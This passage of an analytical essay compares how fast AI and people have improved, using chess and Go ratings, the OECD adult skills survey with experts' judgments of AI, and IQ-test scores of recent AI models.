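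The human rate is much more sensitive to the choice of years. The period from 1985 starts at a low point, while starting from Fischer's peak in 1972 gives a gain of only 1.9 points a year up to 2019. On the December 2026 list, 54 years after that peak, Carlsen's rating was just 19 points above it. A single player's rating is also volatile. According to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, Carlsen lost 19 points in the month before that list, in a tournament played in a faster form of classical chess that now counts towards the main rating.

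From 1985 to 2019, though, machines outpaced people whether or not Elo points are the right unit. The programs went from 1631 to 3529, a range that contains the human range of 2720 to 2872, so their gain is larger on any scale that keeps the ratings in the same order.

Machine progress in chess may also have a ceiling. Regan and colleagues extrapolated from the quality of human moves and estimated that perfect play would rate just under 3600. They checked this by considering a player rated 2800 who can draw one game in fifty against any opponent. That is a score of 1 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 points, so even a perfect opponent could not be rated above about 3600. Nobody knows whether a human could draw that often against perfect play. AI Impacts says it knows of no particular upper limit.

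### Whether human ratings have inflated

Many chess players believe that ratings have inflated, so that 2700 today represents less skill than it did in the 1970s. If so, the small rise in human ratings might not reflect a gain in skill. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, tested this by rating players on the quality of their moves rather than the results of their games.

They collected games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009 in which both players had ratings within 10 points of a round number such as 2500, widening this band for some of the weaker groups. Rybka 3 then evaluated up to 50 possible moves in each position. They skipped the first eight moves of every game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

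Regan and Haworth modelled the probability that a player would choose each possible move, based on how much worse it was than the best one. Simply counting how often players chose the program's favourite move would be a poorer measure of quality, because some positions have an obvious best move that deserves little credit, while others have five moves that are about equally good. The model has two parameters for each group of players. *Sensitivity* describes how well they notice small differences between moves, and *consistency* describes how reliably they avoid bad ones. Regan and Haworth found the parameter values that best matched the players' real choices and converted them to the Elo scale.

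If ratings had inflated, players rated 2600 in the 1970s would have made better moves than players rated 2600 thirty years later. The table shows the ratings Regan and colleagues calculated from the moves.

| Official rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

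The older players are about 20 points better in the top two rows, which would suggest slight inflation, but 29 and 47 points worse in the bottom two, which would suggest deflation. Regan and Haworth concluded that there was little or no inflation. Even 20 points of inflation would account for only a small part of the 152 points the best human rating gained after 1985.

The test is weakest for the highest-rated players. Too few players had ratings near 2700 in the 1970s to form a group, so the comparison over thirty years stops at 2600. Regan and Haworth also estimate that Rybka, at the search depth they used, played at about 2650 to 2700, so its evaluations of higher-rated players' moves are doubtful. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, a later paper by Haworth, Biswas and Regan, lists the absence of rating inflation among several counter-intuitive findings that need further investigation.

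Ratings based on moves can also cover games played before the Elo system existed. Howard Staunton, a leading player of the 1840s, has a rating of 1940 for his major matches. The final stage of the St Petersburg tournament of 1914 has a rating of 2575, and five elite tournaments of 2010 average about 2770. The gain is roughly 5 points a year since Staunton, but only 2 a year since 1914. The figures for single events are noisy. The elite tournament at Linares in 1993 rates 2521, lower than St Petersburg in 1914, while José Raúl Capablanca rates 2936 for his play in New York in 1927.

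Some of the rise at the top may come from growth in the number of players. Nearly 21,000 players had a master's rating of 2203 or more by 2011, far more than in the 1970s, and the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one. Regan and colleagues found that ordinary population growth could explain the increase in masters without any rating inflation. The number of players rated 2700 or higher rose from two in the 1970s to 45 in 2011. It had fallen to between 29 and 35 on the December 2026 list, where the 29th-ranked player was rated 2707 and the 36th was rated 2692.

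Bilalić and colleagues studied the quality of 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021 by each year's top 20 players, juniors and seniors, and by their opponents. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level often know by heart. The top players' accuracy, as judged by Stockfish, improved over the period, although it dipped in 2020 and 2021. It had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best program, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

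There is better evidence that chess computers helped ordinary players. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study finding that in the 1980s, West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. So chess computers probably contributed to the human gain of 4.5 points a year, which might have been even smaller without them.

### How long it takes to cross the human range

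Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress, asked how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human. In chess, they took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for Go, about 20 for the video game StarCraft (up to a high professional level) and 3 for image classification (from an untrained to a trained human's level).

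It is uncertain when Go programs reached human beginner level, because early programs seldom played in human tournaments. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, has evidence only that they had passed it by 1987. The date when programs overtook the best human players is firmer. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Three games are too few to prove much, but a version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The October version was therefore probably better than Ke Jie if he would have lost more than 11 per cent of games against the May version.

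These long crossing times conflict with an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky thinks the difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took years to go from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore go from average person to Einstein almost overnight. Scott Alexander, who set out the disagreement on Slate Star Codex, had found the argument convincing until he saw Grace's data.

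Alexander considered several explanations for the long crossing times:

- Harmful mutations could make people differ widely in ability, even if designing a human brain at all was the hard part. This is Grace's own suggestion.
- The brain may be built for other tasks and play chess very inefficiently, so that the worst human players are close to the worst possible level.
- Machines may be far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others, and so spend a long time with a human-level average.
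- The human range may really be enormous, with Einstein as far from the average person as the average person is from a mouse.

The chess record gives some support to the second explanation. The first complete chess program already played at about beginner level, so machines spent almost no time below the human range. If human beginners play nearly as badly as possible, the human range covers most of the distance from hopeless to excellent play, so machines will take a long time to cross it. Alexander objected that self-driving cars, as he saw them in 2017, had also stalled within the human range, even though brains should be well suited to driving.

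The fourth explanation runs into the problem of units. Alexander tried a measure of brain size relative to body size as a rough stand-in for intelligence. Mice score 0.5 on it, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five, compared with three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points, compared with 2). We can't say which step is bigger without a reason to prefer one calculation.

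Part of the disagreement also comes from which levels of human skill are compared. Alexander recalls that in September 2015 no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game. By the following March, AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Programs therefore crossed the last part of the human range in about six months, though they took more than thirty years to cross all of it. The six-month figure fits Yudkowsky's picture, and the thirty-year figure fits Grace's. Neither tests Yudkowsky's claim directly, because he was writing about general intelligence rather than skill at one game.

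AI Impacts measured crossing times only for machines. In chess we can also measure them for people, since the best players have covered part of the same rating range.

| Lower and upper marks | Best humans | Best programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2720 to 2872, official ratings | 28 years (1985–2013) | about 4 years (2002–2006) |
| 2785 to 2872, first time reached | 41 years (1972–2013) | under 4 years |
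| 1940 to 2770, human ratings from move quality | about 165 years (1840s–2010) | under 22 years |

Machines were at least seven times as fast as people for every pair of marks. The last row is less certain than the first two because it compares human ratings based on moves with machine ratings based on results. Relabelling the Elo scale would not change any of the dates. The ratios are lower than or close to the twelvefold difference in yearly gains, so the two methods broadly agree.

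These figures track the best human player at each date, but an individual learner improves much faster. Bilalić and colleagues give 12 years and 4 months as the record age for becoming a grandmaster, a title whose holders typically have a rating of about 2500. That child therefore went from not knowing the rules to 2500 in at most twelve years, whereas programs took at least 27 years to get there from beginner level. The child could learn from centuries of recorded games and teaching, but so could the program designers. People thus learn chess faster than engineers originally learned to build chess programs, although a program such as AlphaZero can now teach itself to play better than any human in a single training run.

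### Human Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo's arrival let researchers see how top players respond when a much stronger player suddenly appears. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game.

They scored every move with KataGo, a program stronger than any human. For each position, KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The decision quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the human's gives 49, the human scores 97.

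A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence found in no earlier game in the data. A game that first departs from earlier games at move 8 scores 52, and one that does so at move 20 scores 40.

The quality of Go players' decisions hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016–2017, when AlphaGo beat the champions and superhuman programs became available. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The average quality of familiar moves rose by 0.60 points and that of novel moves by 1.11. Novel moves were still worse than familiar ones, but the gap shrank from 0.61 points to 0.09.

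Professional Go may have improved before 2016 even though the line is flat over that period. The model gives each player a separate baseline, so the yearly figures mainly reflect changes within players' careers. If each new generation had been stronger than the last, the improvement would have appeared in the baselines instead. This also makes the later rise more impressive, because it means that established players got better.

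Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment that makes it likely that AI caused the rise, which timing alone can't prove. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while peers with access did. They also cite a study by Choi and colleagues in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

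### Better choices or memorised moves

The professionals chose these moves without a program's help during the game, so the gain is in unaided performance. But they might only have memorised the programs' openings, in which case they would know more good moves without being better at finding them. Shin and colleagues tested for this possibility in several ways.

They first removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining moves still improved after 2016. This evidence is only moderately convincing, because a player could have memorised a move that another program, or another version of KataGo, preferred.

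Later moves are a better test because by move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before, so nobody could have memorised the correct reply to the whole position. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, and for moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have been interrupted.

To check the rise in novelty, they added to the data 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that any sequence players had copied from these games would no longer count as new. The trend in novelty hardly changed.

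Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the only explanation, which seems right, but it could still be a large part of it. A Go board is big enough for the same corner pattern to appear in positions that are new as a whole, so players can reuse a memorised corner sequence in them. The tests also don't show whether players understand the programs' reasoning or have picked up useful rules of thumb from them.

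The improvement did not bring people level with the machines. According to Scientific American, the better play was perhaps not enough to beat superhuman programs consistently. KataGo's moves score 100 by definition, so the quality scale also can't measure how far the programs have improved since.

Chess had no comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues found that the new generation of programs after AlphaZero made no significant difference to the top players, even though Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero". One possible reason is that chess professionals had already trained with stronger-than-human programs for about a decade, whereas Go professionals first got such programs in 2016 or 2017. Another is that the study left out the first ten moves, where new opening ideas would show up most.

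### From one game to intelligence

Chess supports both the claim that machines improved faster than people over the same decades and the claim that they overtook people on the same scale. Chess ratings measure skill fairly for people and programs because the game has stayed the same, and a win required the same thing of either in 1985 as in 2019.

Chess and Go ratings don't fairly compare the general intelligence of people and machines, as Chollet's point about chess implies. Deep Blue played chess at the champion's level but could do nothing else. AlphaZero's learning method also worked for Go, but that is still a much narrower range of tasks than *g* summarises in people. A gain of 1,900 Elo points therefore has no equivalent in IQ points.

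Even in chess, a single rating doesn't show which parts of the game a player is good at. Alexander notes that long after Deep Blue's victory, people still played some parts of the game better than programs did, and that a person and a program together could beat either alone. A single number for intelligence as a whole would leave out many more such differences.

The pace in chess also doesn't carry over to other abilities, since the times AI Impacts collected for machines to cross the human range run from 3 years to about 50. These tasks aren't a random sample, because, as one of Alexander's readers pointed out, people hold contests against machines only where either side could win. The reader noted that nobody held contests in spreadsheets or political networking. Another added that contests are more likely in tasks with a wide human range, because machines spend longer inside it. The long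 crossing times in chess and Go may therefore be unusual, and machines could cross the human range much faster in abilities that nobody has made into a contest.

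## An adult skills test applied to both: the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills

Chess ratings measure skill at one game, and only among tournament players. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tests representative samples of adults on two much more widely used skills, reading and everyday mathematics. It has also asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the same questions.

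### How the survey works

The Survey of Adult Skills, also called PIAAC, tests people aged 16 to 65. About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took part in the first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. The second cycle, with results published in December 2024, covered about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, 27 of which had also taken part in the first.

In the literacy questions, people find, interpret and judge information in texts such as job adverts, emails and web pages. The numeracy questions involve budgets, charts, maps and measurements. In one numeracy question, people use a salesperson's logbook to work out her travel expenses by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance.

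The survey places people and questions on the same 500-point scale. Someone with a score of 300 has a 67 per cent chance of answering a question of difficulty 300, and a better chance on easier ones. The OECD divides most of the scale into bands of 50 points. Level 1 starts at 176, Level 2 at 226, Level 3 at 276, Level 4 at 326 and Level 5 at 376. An adult in the middle of Level 2 can answer 92 per cent of Level 1 questions but 26 per cent of Level 3 questions. As with Elo ratings, the distance between two positions on the scale gives a chance of success, and the zero point is a convention.

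Both cycles included many of the same questions, which let the OECD put their results on one scale. The rest of the test changed, so the OECD adds a "linking error" to the uncertainty of every trend.

### Asking experts to score the machine

No AI system took the test. In 2016, the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer each question, and they replied yes, no or maybe. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes a second round in 2021, with 11 experts, six of them from the first panel. They rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions on a scale from 0 per cent (certain that AI can't do it) to 100 per cent (certain that it can), under three rules:

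- They had to consider techniques that already existed.
- They could assume that a research team had a year and $1 million to adapt those techniques to the test.
- One system had to handle all the literacy questions, and another all the numeracy questions.

The OECD counted ratings of 75 and 100 per cent as yes and ratings of 0 and 25 per cent as no, and left the maybes out of its main measure. It credited AI with answering a question if most of the remaining experts said yes. The machine's score is therefore the share of questions on which most of those experts said yes, whereas a person's score is a probability of success. If the same six experts out of ten said yes to every question and the other four said no, the machine would score 100 per cent. The OECD also tried averaging the ratings, with similar results.

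The table shows the percentage of literacy questions that the experts said AI could answer, and the percentage that an average adult can answer.

| Difficulty of the question | AI, 2016 | AI, 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Level 2 | 71 | 93 | 68 |
| Level 3 | 48 | 68 | 43 |
| Level 4 and above | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| All questions | 55 | 80 | 50 |

On these figures, AI was already slightly ahead of the average adult in 2016. But the experts were judging a hypothetical system that a team could supposedly build within a year.

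The OECD attributes the rise to large language models, which appeared in 2018 and are trained on huge amounts of text. It reports an increase of 45 per cent, with a further 20 per cent expected by 2026. The two figures are not comparable, because the first is the relative increase from 55 to 80 per cent and the second is the difference in percentage points between 80 and 100 per cent. Like any benchmark percentage, neither figure measures how much better AI became at reading.

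The experts agreed fairly well about literacy. On a typical question, 78 per cent of those who gave a definite answer sided with the majority, although a fifth of all answers were "maybe" or "don't know". The six experts who took part both times judged that AI could answer 48 per cent of the questions in 2016 and 85 per cent in 2021, so the change of panel doesn't explain the rise either.

### Why the numeracy result is so uncertain

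In numeracy, AI's score fell by 14 percentage points between the two rounds, to 66 per cent. The OECD calls this implausible, and the most likely explanation is that the experts had different systems in mind. Some imagined a narrow program trained for one type of question, while others imagined a general system that could reason about any everyday mathematical problem, which was much further off. One expert, Vasile Rus, judged that AI could answer 70 per cent of the questions in 2016 but only 2 per cent in 2021, because he had a more general system in mind the second time.

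The panel was divided. Five experts said yes to at most about a fifth of the questions, while four said yes to at least four-fifths. Two-thirds of the experts agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 in literacy. None of the original 11 experts revised a rating after a four-hour discussion.

The OECD then recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI and gave them clearer instructions, but they also disagreed, in their case about timing. Because the field was moving so fast in 2022, three of them expected a year of preparation to close most of the gap, while the fourth rated the techniques as they existed then.

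Even the direction of change depends on which experts we count. Among the six who took part in both rounds, the share of questions that a majority judged machines able to answer rose from about 70 to 86 per cent on the easier questions and from 54 to 93 per cent at Level 3. The numeracy figures therefore can't give a rate of machine progress.

From these verdicts, the OECD concluded that AI could outperform 90 per cent of adults in literacy and 57 to 88 per cent in numeracy. It judged AI to be close to Level 3 in literacy, and 90 per cent of adults are at or below that level. The numeracy estimate is a range because AI resembled a Level 2 adult on the easier questions and a Level 3 adult on the harder ones. About 57 per cent of adults are at or below Level 2 in numeracy, and 88 per cent are at or below Level 3.

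The numeracy range is wide because almost a third of adults are at Level 3, and moving AI up by one level puts it ahead of all of them. The range is not a margin of error, and one that reflected the experts' disagreement would be far wider, since some thought AI could answer almost none of the questions and others thought it could answer almost all of them.

A rough calculation narrows the range. An adult in the middle of Level 2 answers 52 per cent of the numeracy questions correctly, and one in the middle of Level 3 answers 74 per cent. AI's 66 per cent is about two-thirds of the way between them, or a score of about 282, near the bottom of Level 3. The share of adults it outperforms should therefore be much closer to 57 per cent than to 88. The same calculation for literacy puts AI at about 334, just inside Level 4, so the 90 per cent figure does follow from the experts' verdicts.

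A single score doesn't show that people and AI struggle with different questions. One numeracy question asks people to count packaged bottles in a picture, which nearly every adult can do. The experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to a machine. In 2021, they judged that AI could answer 67 per cent of the easiest numeracy questions and 75 per cent of those at Level 2. An adult at Level 2 answers 89 per cent of the easiest questions correctly and 66 per cent of the Level 2 questions. Measurement invariance fails here because the picture question tests counting in people and object recognition in machines.

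### How adults' skills have changed

Adults' skills changed little between the 1990s and the early 2010s, and have since fallen in many countries. According to the OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*, average literacy rose significantly between the two cycles in only two of the 27 countries and economies, Finland and Denmark. It fell in 11 and showed no significant change in 14. Average numeracy rose in eight, fell in seven and showed no significant change in 12. The table gives the change in average score for six countries.

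| Country | Years between tests | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 11 | +15 | +17 |
| Norway | 11 | +4 | +8 |
| Estonia | 11 | +1 | +9 |
| Netherlands | 11 | −2 | +7 |
| Lithuania | 8 | −28 | −22 |
| Poland | 11 | −31 | −21 |

The literacy changes in Norway, Estonia and the Netherlands are too small to be significant. The OECD advises caution about Poland's results, because many people there answered in unusual patterns. Literacy fell by 23 points in Korea and 21 in New Zealand.

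The weakest readers lost the most ground. The share of adults at or below Level 1 in literacy, who can at best find a single piece of information in a short text, rose in half of the countries, and the lowest group in numeracy grew in a third of them. Wexler's *Scores for Adults Are Dropping on Tests of Basic Skills* reports that the share of US adults at or below Level 1 grew from 19 to 28 per cent in literacy between 2017 and 2023, and from 29 to 34 per cent in numeracy. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that, on average across OECD countries, 18 per cent of adults now lack basic proficiency in every skill tested.

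The average can fall without individuals becoming worse readers. Populations have aged and migration has increased, and both older adults and immigrants tend to score lower. Changes within educational groups are also hard to interpret. In nearly every country, literacy fell among adults who hadn't finished secondary school, but this group has been shrinking, and the people who remain in it may be weaker readers than those who left school early in the past.

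The test's format also changed, as it did in the German study of reasoning scores. About a quarter of people took the first survey on paper, and everyone took the second on a tablet. A field trial suggested that the formats were comparable. The new format can't explain the whole pattern, since literacy scores rose in Finland and fell in Poland even though both countries used tablets.

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, shows a clearer decline. More than 760,000 students took it in 2025. The OECD found that average scores across its member countries had fallen since 2015 by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics, a loss it equates to just over a year of learning. Twenty per cent of students were low performers in reading, mathematics and science alike, up from 16 per cent in 2022. In many countries the decline began before the COVID-19 pandemic. Science scores fell less, by 7 points,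 according to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*.

PISA uses its own scale, so its points can't be compared with those of the adult survey. But these students will be young adults when the OECD next runs the adult survey, and unless they catch up, they will lower its average.

### Which side improved faster

For literacy, the experts' judgments support the claim that machines improved faster than people. Average literacy did not rise significantly in 25 of the 27 countries, and where it fell or did not change, any machine gain is faster, no matter how the scale is stretched.

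Finland is a harder test. Its average score rose by 15 points in 11 years, from 281 to 296 (OECD, 2024). Converted into survey scores as before, AI's 55 and 80 per cent are about 277 in 2016 and 334 in 2021. AI therefore went from 281 to 296 in at most five years, less than half the time Finland took.

This crossing time is fragile. If the 2016 panel had credited AI with two more literacy questions, AI would have started above 281 and there would have been no crossing. With only two rounds, we also can't tell whether AI improved steadily or in one jump after 2018.

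The evidence that AI overtook the average adult in literacy is weaker than the evidence that it improved faster. The experts rated the two so closely in 2016 that a few different judgments would have reversed their order. By 2021 they rated AI well above the average adult, so someone could probably have built a system by then that scored higher in literacy.

The survey provides unusually good human data for this comparison. It covers the whole range of adult ability, so it can show what share of people a machine would beat, not only whether the machine would beat the average person or the best one. It also covers roughly the same years as the AI assessments.

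But the survey's questions are too easy to measure machine capability above a fairly low level. The OECD designed it to describe ordinary adults, and even its hardest questions involve tasks such as weighing competing claims in a long text.

### The forecast for 2026

In 2021, the majority view among the experts was that AI would be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. The four added specialists made the same forecast for numeracy. In 2016, three experts had been more cautious, predicting that by 2026 AI would answer 80 per cent of the hardest literacy questions and 40 per cent of the hardest numeracy questions.

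There seems to be no published test of a current model on the survey's own questions, so nobody has checked the forecast directly. One obstacle may be that questions intended for reuse have to stay confidential.

The OECD's *Putting AI to the Test* made the closest direct comparison, using PISA questions to test two versions of GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, against 15-year-olds in 2023. Both versions beat the average student in reading. The OECD's 2023 study describes how quickly language models were already improving at mathematics. When researchers released MATH, a benchmark of difficult problems, in 2021, language models solved at most 7 per cent of them. A year later, Google's Minerva scored 57 per cent on Poland's national mathematics exam, about the average for people who sat it.

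Minerva could read only text, while many of the survey's numeracy questions depend on graphs, maps or photographs. Models that read images have since become common, and the best ones solve much harder mathematics than the survey contains. The forecast is therefore probably right for text-only questions, but it is less certain for those with images. Because it covers "every question", a single failure would make it wrong. The OECD could check the forecast by giving the full test to a current model.

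### From test questions to capability levels

The OECD has since taken a broader approach. In June 2025 it released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which over 50 experts helped to develop. The indicators cover nine human abilities. Three concern the physical world: vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social skills, critical thinking (including awareness of one's own thinking) and acquiring and retaining knowledge.

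Each ability has a five-level scale, with the capabilities hardest for AI towards the top. Each level has a short description of what a system at that level can do accurately and consistently. According to the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, the team's priorities for 2026 include updating the ratings with the latest public evidence.

The indicators avoid some weaknesses of the earlier exercise. They cover far more than reading and arithmetic, and their scales extend further beyond what current systems can do. They also require consistent performance, which excludes a program that answers one question but fails a similar one. Such programs were the main source of confusion in the numeracy ratings.

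But the new scales are less useful for comparing rates. They are only ordinal, and their levels are based on how difficult tasks are for AI, not how many people can do them. Without test scores from a sample of adults, the scales can't show what share of people a system outperforms, or whether people have moved up or down a scale over the same years.

### The race between education and technology

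The title of the OECD's 2023 study echoes *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), a history of American schooling and wages by the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. Their race is between the supply of educated workers and employers' demand for them, which new technology tends to raise. They follow it through the wage premium, meaning how much more educated workers earn than others:

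growth of the premium ≈ (growth of demand − growth of supply) ÷ *σ*

Demand and supply here refer to educated workers relative to other workers. *σ* describes how easily employers can replace one group with the other, and Goldin and Katz use a value of about 1.6. If demand grows by 3 per cent a year and supply by 2 per cent, the premium rises by about 0.6 per cent a year. If supply grows by 4 per cent instead, the premium falls at the same rate.

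In their account, the premium fell during much of the first half of the twentieth century, when American high schools and colleges expanded quickly. It rose after about 1980, when the growth in education slowed and technology kept raising employers' demand for educated workers beyond what schools and colleges supplied.

A wage premium is a price that depends on scarcity, so it doesn't measure intelligence. It can rise while everyone's ability stays the same, because employers want more graduates. It can also fall when more people get a good education, even if that makes the population more able. Trade, unions and minimum wages affect it too.

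The premium doesn't measure the ability of machines either. In Goldin and Katz's race, technology appears only through its effect on the demand for workers. A machine that can't read can raise the demand for educated workers by making them more productive, while an AI that reads well could lower it. The OECD estimated that 59 per cent of workers use literacy every day at work and read no better than the level at which the experts placed AI. If employers gave enough of that work to AI, the pay of good readers could fall without anyone reading less well.

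## IQ tests for AI, and scales based on how rare an ability is among people

The OECD had to rely on experts' opinions because no AI system took its survey, but many AI models have taken IQ tests. The most widely quoted results come from TrackingAI, a website where Maxim Lott tests new models as they appear.

TrackingAI uses two tests. The public one belongs to the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent. In Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, people have 25 minutes to solve 35 visual puzzles. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes with one empty, and people choose the missing shape from six options. The puzzles get harder, but each is worth one point and wrong answers lose no points. Someone who guessed every time would get about six right.

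Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), a Croatian report on the rankings, explains how the models take this test. Models that can process images receive the original drawings, and the others receive written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI can repeat the question up to ten times, and it scores the latest answer. The published IQ is the average of the model's seven most recent attempts. People normally take the test once, with a time limit.

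Lott wrote the other test himself and keeps it offline so that the questions can't end up in training data. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that he used it to check a surprising result from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that had solved 25 of the 35 public puzzles. o1 kept its lead over other models on the offline test.

### One model with two scores

OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one at its release in April 2025. On the usual bell curve, about 1 person in 122 scores above 136, and about 1 in 7 above 116. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* also gives both scores for several other models.

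| Model, April 2025 | Public test | Offline test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, questions in words | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o1 Pro, questions as images | 86 | 97 | −11 |

o3 may well have seen the public questions in training, since they are online. Part of the difference could also come from the scoring. Both tests use a human average of 100, and CryptoSlate complains that TrackingAI doesn't explain how it converts answers to IQ points. If the offline questions are harder than the conversion allows for, every model would score lower on them, whether or not it had seen the public ones.

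Neither explanation is enough by itself. A single error in the conversion would lower all the offline scores by a similar amount, but the first four models lost between 9 and 31 points. Leaked answers could only raise a public score, but o1 Pro scored 11 points lower on the public test when it had to read the images. TrackingAI published no error margins with these scores, so some of the spread may also be chance. The 20-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much o3 gained from familiar questions.

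The offline score is still the safer of the two, but it doesn't remove the benefit of practice, because a model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles will find new ones easier. Familiarity with such puzzles may have helped people in the same way during the twentieth century.

### Scores in 2026

By April 2026, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and a version of GPT-5.4 Pro that received images shared the top public score of 145, according to Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026). The top score in the 2025 edition of the same ranking was 135, for o3 (Voronoi's *Ranked*, 2026). Around the same time as the 2026 ranking, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Each score is an average that changes with each new attempt, which might explain the conflict. The 5-point difference matters because about 1 person in 740 scores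 above 145, but only 1 in 2,300 scores above 150.

The top models may be close to the maximum score on the public test. A score of 25 out of 35 put o1 ahead of nine people in ten, which corresponds to an IQ of about 119. If a perfect score corresponds to an IQ of 145 to 150, each of the last ten puzzles adds roughly 3 points, so Grok's four-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro could come from one or two puzzles. Mensa Norway doesn't state a maximum. If it is 145, the two leading models had already reached it, and the reported 150 is wrong.

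Offline scores have also risen. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that several versions of GPT-5.6, including those given images, scored 136 on the offline test in July 2026, while Claude 5 Fable scored 130. o3 had matched GPT-5.6's score on the public test 15 months earlier.

At the twentieth-century rate of 3 points a decade, the human average takes 50 years to rise from 100 to 115. OpenAI's models crossed that range on the offline test in eleven months, between GPT-4o, which scored 64 and came out in May 2024, and o3, which scored 116. Even if o3's score was a little too high, GPT-5.6 had certainly passed 115 within 26 months of GPT-4o's release. On the offline test, AI has improved faster than people and overtaken the average person. Whether the same is true of intelligence depends on what the test measures when an AI model takes it.

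### An IQ without an IQ test

Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, estimates the IQ of AI models from their benchmark results instead of giving them an IQ test. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), his website, AI IQ, combines 12 benchmarks in four areas: abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. Shea converts each result to IQ points using a curve he calibrated by hand, then averages the four areas. He limits how many points a model can earn from benchmarks that are easy or may have leaked into training data, and he lowers a model's score if results are missing.

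In May 2026 the site gave GPT-5.5 an IQ of about 136. It gave GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2023, about 75, so the best models had gained roughly 60 points in 30 months, or 24 points a year. The offline test shows a gain of 16 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.6. The two rates cover different periods and come from different methods, and Shea's rate depends directly on how he drew the curves. If he redrew the curves for one area so that every model scored 20 points higher there, every model's IQ would rise by 5 points.

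An IQ of 136 on this site also doesn't show how the model ranks among people, because Shea's curves seem to be based on his own judgement of how hard the benchmarks are, not on a human sample.

The table shows how much the method can change the result for models of the same generation.

| Model | Public test, in words | Public test, as images | AI IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 | – |
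| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 | 131 (as "GPT-5.4") |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 141 | 132 | 131 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 | 129 |

About 96 per cent of people would beat GPT-5.4 Pro when the puzzles are in words, but hardly anyone would when the same puzzles are images. Its verbal score of 73 probably reflects a problem in how the model received or answered the questions, especially since Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) gives its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, 73 on the public test and 130 offline. Claude's drop from 130 to 82 looks more like a real weakness with images.

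### The same puzzle can test different abilities

To solve a matrix puzzle, a person has to notice the relevant features of a drawing and then work out the rule that connects them. When someone describes the drawing to a model in words, the description already picks out the features, so the model only has to work out the rule. This makes the test easier in one respect, although most people would probably find the puzzle harder without the picture.

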